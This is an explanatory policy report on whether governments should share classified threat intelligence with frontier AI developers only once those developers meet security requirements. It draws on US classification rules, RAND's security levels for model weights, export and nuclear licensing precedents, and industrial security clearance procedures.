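# Conditioning the sharing of classified threat information with AI developers on their security practices

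## What is shared, with whom, and what a security condition can cover

Conditional sharing of classified threat information is a proposed policy for protecting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from theft and sabotage. A government would tell AI companies what its intelligence services know about would-be attackers, but only once those companies had met certain security requirements. The policy concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three are American, as is most of the relevant law.

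The policy's effect would depend heavily on what the security requirements cover. A government can ask a company to protect only the classified information it receives, or to protect everything else it owns as well. The broader requirement demands much more of the company and has a different rationale.

### Classified information and who may see it

Information is classified when a government formally marks it because its disclosure would damage national security. In the United States, the basic rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it sets three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official who has significant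 doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Reports on foreign spies can be classified because intelligence activities, sources and methods are one of the order's eight subject categories.

A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must find the person eligible, which is commonly called granting a personnel clearance. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need-to-know, which means executive-branch officials have determined that the person requires the specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". A security chief who wants to protect her employer's property is not obviously performing a governmental function, although helping the government to frustrate a foreign intelligence service might count as assisting in one. Officials make that judgement, and the order gives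 a company no enforceable right to receive anything.

The order allows agencies to share classified information with a "U.S. entity", which includes private companies serving as part of the nation's critical infrastructure, if the recipients meet the same three tests. The order predates the frontier AI industry and does not settle whether an AI developer belongs in that group. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must keep both the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum, and the information stays classified.

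The more common way to share a report with someone who lacks a clearance is to change the document. A tearline is a version of an intelligence report that keeps the substance but removes the sources, methods and operational details, so that the agency can release it under looser controls and, where possible, at a lower classification or none. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. Agencies should generally issue threat reports with tearlines attached. When one agency asks another for a tearline that does not yet exist, the other should normally respond within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The directive is still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

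The directive requires raw threat reports, which analysts have not yet evaluated, to carry an unclassified tearline if they identify a specific domestic target or method of attack. A raw report that named an AI company as a target would seem to qualify, so some warnings ought to be able to reach a developer with no cleared staff. But agencies may omit some kinds of information from a tearline, including counterintelligence information. A report that a foreign service is trying to recruit a laboratory's engineers is clearly counterintelligence, so the developer might get a warning without the details it most wants.

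### Three kinds of threat information

Threat information is information about attackers' intentions, methods, targets and technical traces that a defender can use to protect itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, sorts this information by the kind of decision it informs.

Strategic information is high-level and long-term, and is mainly for executives. An assessment that a particular state intends to steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) would be strategic, because it could help a company decide how much to spend on security and which attackers to defend against. Operational information describes a campaign. For example, it might describe how a hacking group is sending forged emails to staff at several AI laboratories and what the group does once it gets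 in. Managers and analysts can use this to design defences. Tactical information is detail that soon goes out of date and that a security team uses immediately, such as a malicious network address that the team can block to stop attackers from using it to control infected machines.

These kinds of information probably differ in how much usefulness they lose when an agency removes the secrets. An agency can share an address without explaining who found it, and the government already publishes a good deal of comparable material. Mitch and colleagues cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Operational information is sometimes published too, and they cite an October 2024 joint report in which American agencies described an Iranian password-guessing campaign against critical infrastructure. A foreign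 government's intentions are harder to share without exposing how an intelligence service learned of them, because only a few people or messages could have revealed them. If classified access gives a developer something it could not get otherwise, it is most likely to be strategic information.

Mitch and colleagues sketch how a tearline might work for AI laboratories. Intelligence agencies would write one about a current phishing campaign and send it to a single lead agency, which would pass it to the laboratories' security teams. The teams would search their systems for the traces described and report back, even if they found nothing. The lead agency would then pool the answers, remove the companies' names, and send the result to the intelligence agencies. It would also give further details to the laboratories that found traces. The alternative is to give a few employees security clearances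 and show them the full report. That allows closer cooperation, but the employees need access to a specially secured room and cannot share what they learn with most of their colleagues.

### Why frontier developers are targets

Model weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of nearly everything a developer has paid for. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research. The thief still has to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret, and the weights may reveal it. The thief also has to pay for the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are for older models, but they show how much less it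 costs to run a model than to train one. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. There is less public evidence about foreign states. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that people using false identities have applied to work there and that it expects more to do so. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called state-sponsored espionage a reality for AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate,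 State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He was speaking after the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, but he did not attribute the device to a state. Developers and officials are acting as though a government will try to steal a frontier model's weights, but none of this establishes that one has. If an intelligence service knows more, that knowledge is presumably classified.

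RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get into a system, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. It grouped the defences into five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the most capable attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

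| Level | Attackers the level is meant to stop | One measure the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Servers hold all the weights; local devices hold none |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the company's own insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
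| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network holds the weights, except for those in production use |

RAND offered the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and some of the measures still lack any formal standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5 and expected that doing so would take help from the national security community.

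### Handling conditions and company-wide conditions

A handling condition is a requirement to protect the shared information itself. Such conditions come from the Obama administration's order, which requires anyone who passes classified information outside the executive branch to ensure that it receives protection equivalent to what it would have inside. In practice that means cleared staff, signed agreements and an approved room. A company that wants to keep classified documents on its own premises also needs a facility clearance, which includes a check for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

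A company-wide security condition requires the recipient to secure its wider business, including its model weights, before it receives any classified information. It uses access to that information as an incentive to secure everything else. The order's three tests cover only the reader and the information, so a person can pass them while working for a company that leaves its most valuable property unsecured.

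Larkfield, an invented developer, has 600 employees. Its head of security and one senior engineer hold Secret clearances and have signed nondisclosure agreements, and an agency has determined that they need to know about a foreign group's campaign against AI laboratories. Once a month they drive to a government building, leave their phones at the door and read the latest reports in a secure room. They take nothing away. Larkfield therefore has no classified documents or network to protect, and it meets every handling condition the government could reasonably set.

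At the office, 200 researchers can open the company's newest weights from ordinary laptops, and some keep copies there for convenience. That falls short of SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic professionals, and well short of what would hinder a state. A forged email to one researcher might be enough to steal Larkfield's model without exposing the government's secret, and it could come from the same group described in the reports. The two readers may even have expected the attack. They could press for tighter rules on laptops, but they could not tell the researchers why.

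A developer can also improve its own security while losing its ability to read classified reports. Suppose Larkfield moves its weights behind a narrow software interface, monitors every use and reaches SL3, but both of its cleared employees resign the same year. It now guards its own property far better than before, but no one there is cleared to read a Secret report.

The distinction is less clear for tactical information. A malicious network address is of little use in a reading room, because someone has to load it into the tools that monitor the company's network. If the address is still classified, the duty of equivalent protection applies in those tools too, so a handling condition begins to cover the company's own machines, though only those that hold the address. The two demands also begin to look alike at the top of the scale, since RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what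 the government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, some of its most closely held material. A developer at SL2 or SL3 is far below that level.

### Three views on what to require

One view is that the government should share classified threat information only with developers with verified company-wide security. Another is that it should share quickly with any willing developer that can protect the information it receives. A third is that it should impose security duties directly, through legislation or the terms on which it buys AI systems, rather than as a condition of sharing.

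Real proposals do not always fit one of these exactly. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center, which puts her nearest to those who want to share quickly. Current US policy, which stresses voluntary exchange, is also nearest to that group. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. That is an argument for direct duties, though a government could impose them and also share intelligence. Mitch and colleagues describe four models of governance: binding standards for high-risk developers, authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies, certification by the industry itself, and voluntary collaboration. They put intelligence-sharing in the voluntary model, which they rate lowest for the security it would achieve. A company-wide condition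 would link intelligence-sharing to the enforcement of a security standard, whereas they keep the two separate.

The disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is whether a developer would change its security to get the information. A company that can already read the tearlines may decide that the full report is not worth rebuilding its systems for. The second is whether anyone can verify a developer's security against capable states when experts disagree about what would stop them. The third is what legal form of the condition would hold up. Existing tests for access apply to people and to information, so a condition that covers a company's whole business may need its own legal basis in a contract, a framework agreement (the standard terms on which a government and a company exchange threat information) or a new statute.

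## How export and nuclear licences attach security conditions

Export and nuclear law in the United States have relied on licences for decades. The law prohibits an activity, such as sending certain computer chips abroad, unless a company gets permission from an agency. The agency grants permission on conditions, which may include security measures. The company then reports on what it does and may have to admit inspectors. If it breaks the terms, it can lose the licence or face a penalty. Both bodies of law contain rules that make access to something sensitive depend on how well the recipient protects it.

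Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear industry's, and found that compliance depends on four things: an agency with the authority and expertise to run the regime, clear requirements, a way to check them, and a way to enforce them. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. Licensing makes enforcement easier because the agency can revoke a company's licence.

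### How an export licence works

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have ordinary commercial uses but could also help a foreign military or intelligence service. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Many exports don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

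Part 750 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, sets out how a company's licence application is reviewed. Officials consider the item and its proposed use, the reliability of everyone involved, and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each has 30 days after receiving it to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. If a department makes no recommendation, the bureau treats it as having no objection. The government must decide the application within 90 days or refer it to the President.

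The 90 days do not include time spent on any pre-licence check, in which officials establish who the foreign recipient is and whether the application described it accurately. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, the bureau weighs that in its decision. The time an applicant spends considering conditions the bureau has proposed is also excluded, which gives the two sides room to negotiate. If the bureau intends to refuse the application, its notice must list any changes that might allow approval.

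A licence covers only the items, use and parties described in the application, and it usually lasts four years. The exporter is responsible for most of the conditions and must explain them in writing to any other company they apply to. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. The bureau can change, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and it can order the return of a shipment already on its way.

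Many licence conditions limit resale or use, but some concern security. A company that wants to send a satellite abroad for launch needs a technology control plan approved by the Defense Department and an encryption control plan approved by the National Security Agency. It must also arrange for the Defense Department to monitor the launch activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a security safeguard plan for high-performance computers going to certain countries, signed by the end user, to ensure that the computers are used for peaceful purposes.

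Both requirements protect the exported item, so they are closer to the handling conditions on classified documents than to a company-wide security condition. A satellite maker with a sound plan for the launch site could have poor security at its headquarters and still meet the terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tried to keep conditions few. Its *Standard License Condition FAQs* describe an effort to stop copying into licences duties that the regulations already impose.

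A security condition on a licence lasts only as long as the law prohibits the activity without a licence. If the government drops the licence requirement for an item, exporters and foreign recipients no longer have to follow the conditions on earlier licences for it.

### Foreign staff and technology control plans

If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This applies even if nothing crosses a border. Releases to permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Larkfield, the invented developer, might need a licence before it could show an engineer on a work visa how to make a controlled chip.

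A company usually writes a technology control plan to show that only authorised staff will see such technology. The plan sets out who may enter which rooms, which servers hold the files, and how the company will keep everyone else away from both. When the bureau licenses the release of technology to a company, Part 750 extends the permission to the company's regular foreign employees at the approved site, unless a condition excludes people from particular countries.

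The State Department licenses exports of weapons and military technology under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The conditions it attaches to a licence are called provisos. A proviso might allow a company to explain how to maintain a radar but not how to design one. A company that breaks a proviso violates the regulations even if it had a licence for the export.

One exemption in those rules, 22 CFR 126.18, replaces advance permission with a standing security requirement. A foreign company already approved to receive unclassified military technology can share it with employees who hold another country's citizenship, without separate approval for them, if it has effective procedures to keep the technology from unauthorised recipients and uses. It can meet this requirement by relying on security clearances from the government of the country where it operates. Otherwise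 it must screen the employees for substantive contacts with embargoed countries, such as regular travel or business ties, and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. A company that screens its employees must also keep a technology security plan and five years of screening records, which US officials can demand to see.

The State Department does not have to approve the plan first, so the exemption is quick to use. But officials may not discover careless screening until after the technology has leaked.

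### Validated End-User authorisation

Under the Validated End-User authorisation, the government can also vet a named foreign company once and then let exporters send it eligible items without seeking a licence each time. The General version covers companies in China and India.

Before approving a company, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the factors listed in section 748.15 of the regulations, including the company's record of following US export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, its technology control plan and its relationships with other companies. The bureau's application instructions also require the company to sign a statement that includes consent to on-site reviews by US officials. Once approved, the company must promptly report any important change in what it told the bureau. It can use the items only at facilities it controls, unless the bureau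 authorises a transfer.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce must agree unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote. A company that is not admitted can still receive goods under ordinary licences.

Good security does not guarantee that a company will keep its status. In a rule that took effect on 31 December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew this status from SK hynix and Samsung chip plants in China, and described the step as closing a loophole. A company that spends heavily to qualify for standing access has to allow for a change in policy.

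### The AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the scheme to data centres. The bureau wanted operators to commit to extensive physical and digital security, assist with on-site reviews and report on their operations in return for standing access to advanced AI chips.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also created the first US export control on model weights, under classification number 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations unless the developer had published their weights.

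A data-centre operator could avoid much of the licensing by becoming a validated end-user. A company based in the United States or a listed ally could apply for a "universal" authorisation that covered most of the world. Other companies could apply for a "national" authorisation, which capped computing power, for each country where they wanted to build. An operator with a universal authorisation could keep no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single unlisted country. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States.

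The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set the security terms. The main ones were unusually specific.

| Area | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Digital security | Meet the standard for FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal programme for approving cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor attest to this every year |
| Buildings | Have no windows in server core areas, and use either a guard patrol at all hours or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response |
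| Stored weights | Keep the most capable models' weights on devices that no other organisation uses, and cap the rate at which information can leave through each interface |
| Access to weights | Allow only a narrow, reviewed software interface wherever someone could otherwise extract the weights in six months or less |
| Staff | Refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and run a programme to detect insider threats |
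| Owners | Pass a test for foreign ownership, control or influence that borrowed from the rules for cleared defence contractors |

These terms came close to a company-wide security condition. To receive chips under a standing authorisation, the operator had to protect model weights, vet its staff and show that no hostile state had leverage over its owners. Some of the measures resemble those at SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, though the guidelines did not require hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data.

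The terms would have reached fewer AI developers than this suggests. Operators needed the authorisation to take chips abroad, so a developer that trained and ran its models only in American data centres had no reason to accept the terms. The guidelines also exempted the deliberate publication of weights, since theft is no longer a concern once the weights are public.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. In August 2026 the regulations still gave 15 January 2026 as the deadline for the main security measures, although nobody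 was enforcing it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the weight control and the data-centre authorisation among the provisions removed. It does not list the General authorisation for companies in China and India.

Because the bureau never enforced the diffusion rule, there is no record of whether operators would have improved their security to get chips. The rule shows that officials could write security requirements for model weights that an outside assessor could check. It also shows that a new administration can easily drop such requirements when they exist only in regulations.

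### Chip rules in late 2026

The November rule attaches different conditions to chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of the bureau's measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The bureau decides applications case by case.

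The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later starts serving restricted customers, its operator must get authorisation then, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers and keep records of the answers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

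Other requirements depend on the destination. Before the November rule, exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients in those five countries are exempt if they have American headquarters or an American parent and the supplier reports its shipments. Holland & Knight also describe a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

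Advance vetting is also still used for chip designers, who can apply for a place on an approved list. Approval spares the factories that make their chips some of the licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers much the same factors for this list as for validated end-users, including the applicant's compliance record and its ability to prevent diversion.

The new conditions mainly concern who will use the chips. The detailed terms on protecting model weights are gone, although the bureau could still write security terms into an individual licence. A developer's security therefore affects its access to chips less than it would have under the diffusion rule.

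WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has legal authority for everything in the November rule. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A company-wide condition on threat information could meet a similar objection, since an agency would be using its control over the information to regulate security across the whole company.

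### Nuclear access permits

Export licences deal with things that companies already have. Nuclear law also has a scheme for showing companies secrets that the government has.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Information remains Restricted Data until the government removes it from the category. A company that wanted to enrich uranium commercially would need some of this information, so the Department of Energy can grant it an access permit under 10 CFR Part 725.

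The permit covers Restricted Data that applies to civil uses of atomic energy. A company can apply for its own business purposes, without a government contract. To see Confidential data, it must show a potential use in its "business, trade or profession", while Secret data requires it to show a need.

Larkfield's head of security would find a rule like Part 725 easier to meet than the need-to-know test in the Obama administration's order, which requires a governmental function. Protecting her employer's property would probably be a good enough reason under such a rule.

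Even with a permit, each person who reads the data needs a personnel clearance. The company must also protect the data under 10 CFR Part 1016, which gives the department power to review and inspect its security arrangements. Foreign corporations and people who are not US citizens cannot apply for a permit.

Part 725 is therefore the closest precedent for the part of the proposal that would give a private company classified information for its own purposes. It is a poor precedent for requiring security across the whole company, because its requirements cover only the Restricted Data, the people who handle it, and the places where they do so.

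Threat information also differs from nuclear information. A method of enriching uranium stays useful for years, while a report on a hacking campaign may be out of date within weeks. Describing the method does not usually expose a spy, but a careless sentence in the report could reveal how an intelligence service got into the hackers' network. Part 725 also applies only to Restricted Data, so a frontier developer could not use it to request such a report, and a permit for threat information would need its own legal basis.

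The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, has separate rules on classified information in 10 CFR Part 95. They apply to companies that need such information for an activity the Commission regulates, such as uranium enrichment. Before it grants a facility clearance, the Commission reviews the company's security plan and foreign ownership. It can also inspect the company and penalise violations.

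Most of the Commission's requirements for guarding plants and nuclear material are in a separate part of its regulations, 10 CFR Part 73, and operators must follow them whether or not they see classified documents. The Commission can make security a condition of operating a plant, so it does not need to offer classified information as a reward for it. American AI developers need no federal licence to train or run a model, so an agency that wanted to secure model weights would need another form of leverage.

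### What carries over to threat information

The Validated End-User authorisation is probably the most useful model for a sharing programme, because the government vets recipients in advance. An individual export application can take 90 days, and a hacker's network address would be worthless by then. An approved developer could receive reports as soon as they were ready, if it accepted on-site reviews and told the government about major changes in its security. A developer that failed the vetting could still receive unclassified tearlines, much as a rejected end-user can still receive goods under ordinary licences.

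Export controls prohibit a company from exporting certain goods it already holds, such as chips, without a licence. A company that is refused loses the sale, so it will accept a good deal of inspection to get the licence. Threat information belongs to the government, and no company has a right to receive it, so an agency can refuse to share it without any such prohibition. But a developer that is refused loses only the information, and can carry on training and selling models as before.

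Enforcement would be weaker for the same reason. The government can fine or prosecute an exporter that breaks a licence condition, and it can prosecute people who leak classified information. But if a developer protected the reports and neglected security in the rest of its business, the agency's main remedy under a sharing programme would be to stop sharing.

Cutting off an insecure developer's access to threat information could make its weights easier to steal, because the developer would know less about the people trying to steal them. Revoking a chip licence, by contrast, reduces the number of chips that reach a recipient the bureau does not trust. An agency that cuts off a developer could also lose the developer's reports of attacks.

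An agency has to be satisfied with a developer's handling of secrets before it shares any, because it cannot take back a briefing the way the bureau can order a ship to turn round. It could share before the rest of the company's security is good enough and set a deadline for improvements. The diffusion rule would similarly have let data-centre operators qualify in 2025 if they promised to meet its main security terms by January 2026.

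## How a company becomes eligible to hold classified information

American law already attaches security conditions to any classified report that an agency gives a private company. Some apply to the employee who reads the report and others to the company. Officials designed most of them for defence contractors, which need classified information to build what the government has ordered. Several are poorly suited to an AI developer that wants to know who is trying to steal its model weights.

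### The handling condition in existing law

Section 4.1 of the Obama administration's order contains both the three tests a person must meet to read classified information and the duty of equivalent protection. It also forbids taking classified information off official premises without authorisation.

The official who releases classified information remains responsible for protecting it, whatever the company promises. An official who lets a developer take away a Secret report, knowing it will sit in an unlocked desk, violates the order. Some handling condition is therefore already required, and the government only has to decide how to meet it. The simplest way is to keep the report in a government room and let cleared people read it there. Before letting the company hold a copy, officials must determine that it can protect one.

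These rules rest mainly on the President's own authority. The Supreme Court has said that the President's power over access to classified information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Some readers take this to mean that the power is complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). Congress has also legislated on access. A 1994 provision in the U.S. Code directs the President to establish procedures for it, and the Clinton administration's *Access to Classified Information* (1995) applied the same three tests to the staff of agencies and their contractors. A President could probably rewrite most of the rules by order, without Congress.

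### Sponsors, agreements and cleared managers

Until 1993, agencies ran separate security programmes for their contractors. That January, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12829, which replaced them with the National Industrial Security Program. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) made the program's operating manual a binding regulation, 32 CFR Part 117.

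Five agencies can clear companies under the programme: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and ODNI. The Defense Department does most of the clearing through its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined DCSA's performance in *Industrial Security* (2026). It reported that DCSA handles 90 to 95 per cent of the government's classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

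A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. It needs a sponsor under section 117.9 of the regulation (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). The sponsor can be a government contracting activity, which is an office authorized to buy for its agency, or a company that already has a clearance. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage, but the sponsored company must need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement.

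An intelligence analyst who wants to warn a developer would have to persuade a contracting office that the warning serves a government requirement. The developer might not have to sell the government anything, because the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines "classified contract" to include licences, grants and agreements. An agreement to exchange threat information could perhaps qualify, if the contracting office were willing to treat it as a classified contract.

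The company then signs DD Form 441, a security agreement with the Defense Department. It agrees to follow the manual and to let officials inspect how it does so. The agreement does not require the government to give the company any work or to pay for its security.

Three managers must hold clearances: the senior management official, who is usually the chief executive; the facility security officer, who runs the security programme; and an official responsible for insider threats. The security officer and the insider-threat official must be American citizens and employees of the company. DCSA can require other managers to obtain clearances. If the chief executive's clearance investigation is still under way, the board can formally exclude her from classified information so that the company's application can proceed, but it cannot do this for the security officer or the insider-threat official.

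Section 117.9 also requires the company itself to exist under American law, be located in the United States, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. The company must have enough cleared employees to run the programme, and it must not be under so much foreign influence that clearing it would be inconsistent with the national interest.

### Foreign owners

A company must disclose its foreign connections, such as foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, on Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. DCSA considers a company to be under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. GAO notes that this includes cases where a foreign government is not using that power but could do so later.

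A company under FOCI can still be eligible, because DCSA can accept an arrangement that limits what the foreign owner may see and decide. The limits are stricter when the owner has more power.

| Arrangement | When officials normally use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner has no right to a board seat and too few votes to win one | The board certifies that the owner will not have access to classified or export-controlled information |
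| Security control agreement | The owner is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company | The owner keeps its seat, and at least one government-approved outside director joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | The owner keeps a voice in the business, while approved outside directors help to keep it away from secrets; access to the most sensitive categories may need further approval |
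| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company and gives up most of that control | Cleared American citizens exercise nearly all of the owner's voting rights |

Under the stronger arrangements, the company also sets up a Government Security Committee to make sure the company follows its own procedures for protecting classified and export-controlled information.

DCSA released a new version of the form in 2025. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that contractors objected to its question about agreements with foreign persons at the committee's March 2026 meeting. They said the question was so broad that answering it took months of internal work on irrelevant commercial deals. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days. An AI developer with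 business customers in dozens of countries and new investors every few months could spend a lot of time on this form.

### Rooms, computers and inspections

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval from DCSA to store classified documents. Many cleared companies never ask for it, and their employees see classified material at a government site or another contractor's site. This appears to be the usual case, since GAO's figures for 2023 show about two-thirds of cleared facilities on the slower inspection schedule, which is for sites that hold no classified material and have no FOCI arrangement.

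A company needs an approved safe or a protected storage area to keep ordinary Secret documents. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures. Much intelligence reporting is also labelled sensitive compartmented information, which people may read only in an accredited secure room. To receive reports electronically, a company needs a separate authorisation for the computers.

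Waits for these approvals vary widely. At the March meeting, a DCSA official said that authorising a classified computer system took an average of 64 days, against a limit of 90. Contractors said a backlog at one accrediting organisation had increased the wait for secure facilities to 12 to 18 months.

Clearing individual employees also takes a long time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in September 2026 that contractors' employees were waiting an average of 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret. In both cases, officials spent longer deciding on the completed file than investigators had spent compiling it. These timings may be inexact, since a separate GAO review found that 86 per cent of the clearance timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate. The director of the Defense Department's clearance appeals office told the March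 meeting that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

Those averages are for individuals, but a company cannot get a final facility clearance until its key managers have their individual clearances. A developer with no cleared staff would therefore probably wait at least six months. DCSA can choose to grant an interim clearance sooner, but even then, a warning about a current hacking campaign would be out of date by the time a new company could receive it.

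After a company joins the programme, DCSA is supposed to inspect its sites, as a baseline, every 12 months if they hold classified material or have a FOCI arrangement, and every 18 months otherwise. Inspectors give one of five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory, and return within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one. DCSA has struggled to keep to this schedule. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review and the agency completed 3,618 reviews. By 2025 it was completing 4,634 a year, with 479 staff working on industrial security.

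Some of those reviews are remote. In 2019 DCSA started the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center to reduce the workload of its regional inspectors. The centre deals with companies that hold no classified material on site. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and participants in every one said the centre had too few people. A developer that only sent employees to read reports in a government building would probably come under this centre, so an inspector might never visit its offices.

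In fiscal year 2025 DCSA recorded 815 security violations. Contractors reported most of them, and these mainly concerned "data spills", in which classified information turns up on an unclassified computer. A spill brings the company's ordinary network to DCSA's attention, but the clean-up is meant to remove the classified information, not to assess how well the company protects everything else on that network.

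DCSA can temporarily invalidate the clearance of a company that stops meeting the requirements, which gives the company time to fix the problem. Until it does, it cannot win new classified contracts, although it can continue existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees. If the company will not or cannot fix the problem, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

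Invalidation threatens a defence contractor's future sales, but a developer that joined the programme only to receive threat reports would have none at stake.

### Access without a classified contract

An agency can avoid most of this process if it only wants to brief someone. Part 117 does not limit an agency's power to give access to any individual it designates, and it treats such access as outside the industrial security programme. The person must still meet the three tests in the Obama administration's order, but her employer doesn't need a facility clearance.

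Executive Order 13549, signed by President Obama in 2010, created a programme for giving security clearances to people in state, local and tribal governments and in the private sector. It covers owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and people who cannot get a clearance through the contractor programme but who the Secretary of Homeland Security determines need one. The second category could include an AI developer's head of security even if her company did not count as critical infrastructure. Clearances under the order normally go no higher than Secret, with higher access decided case by case. They apply to the person and do not authorise her company to store classified information.

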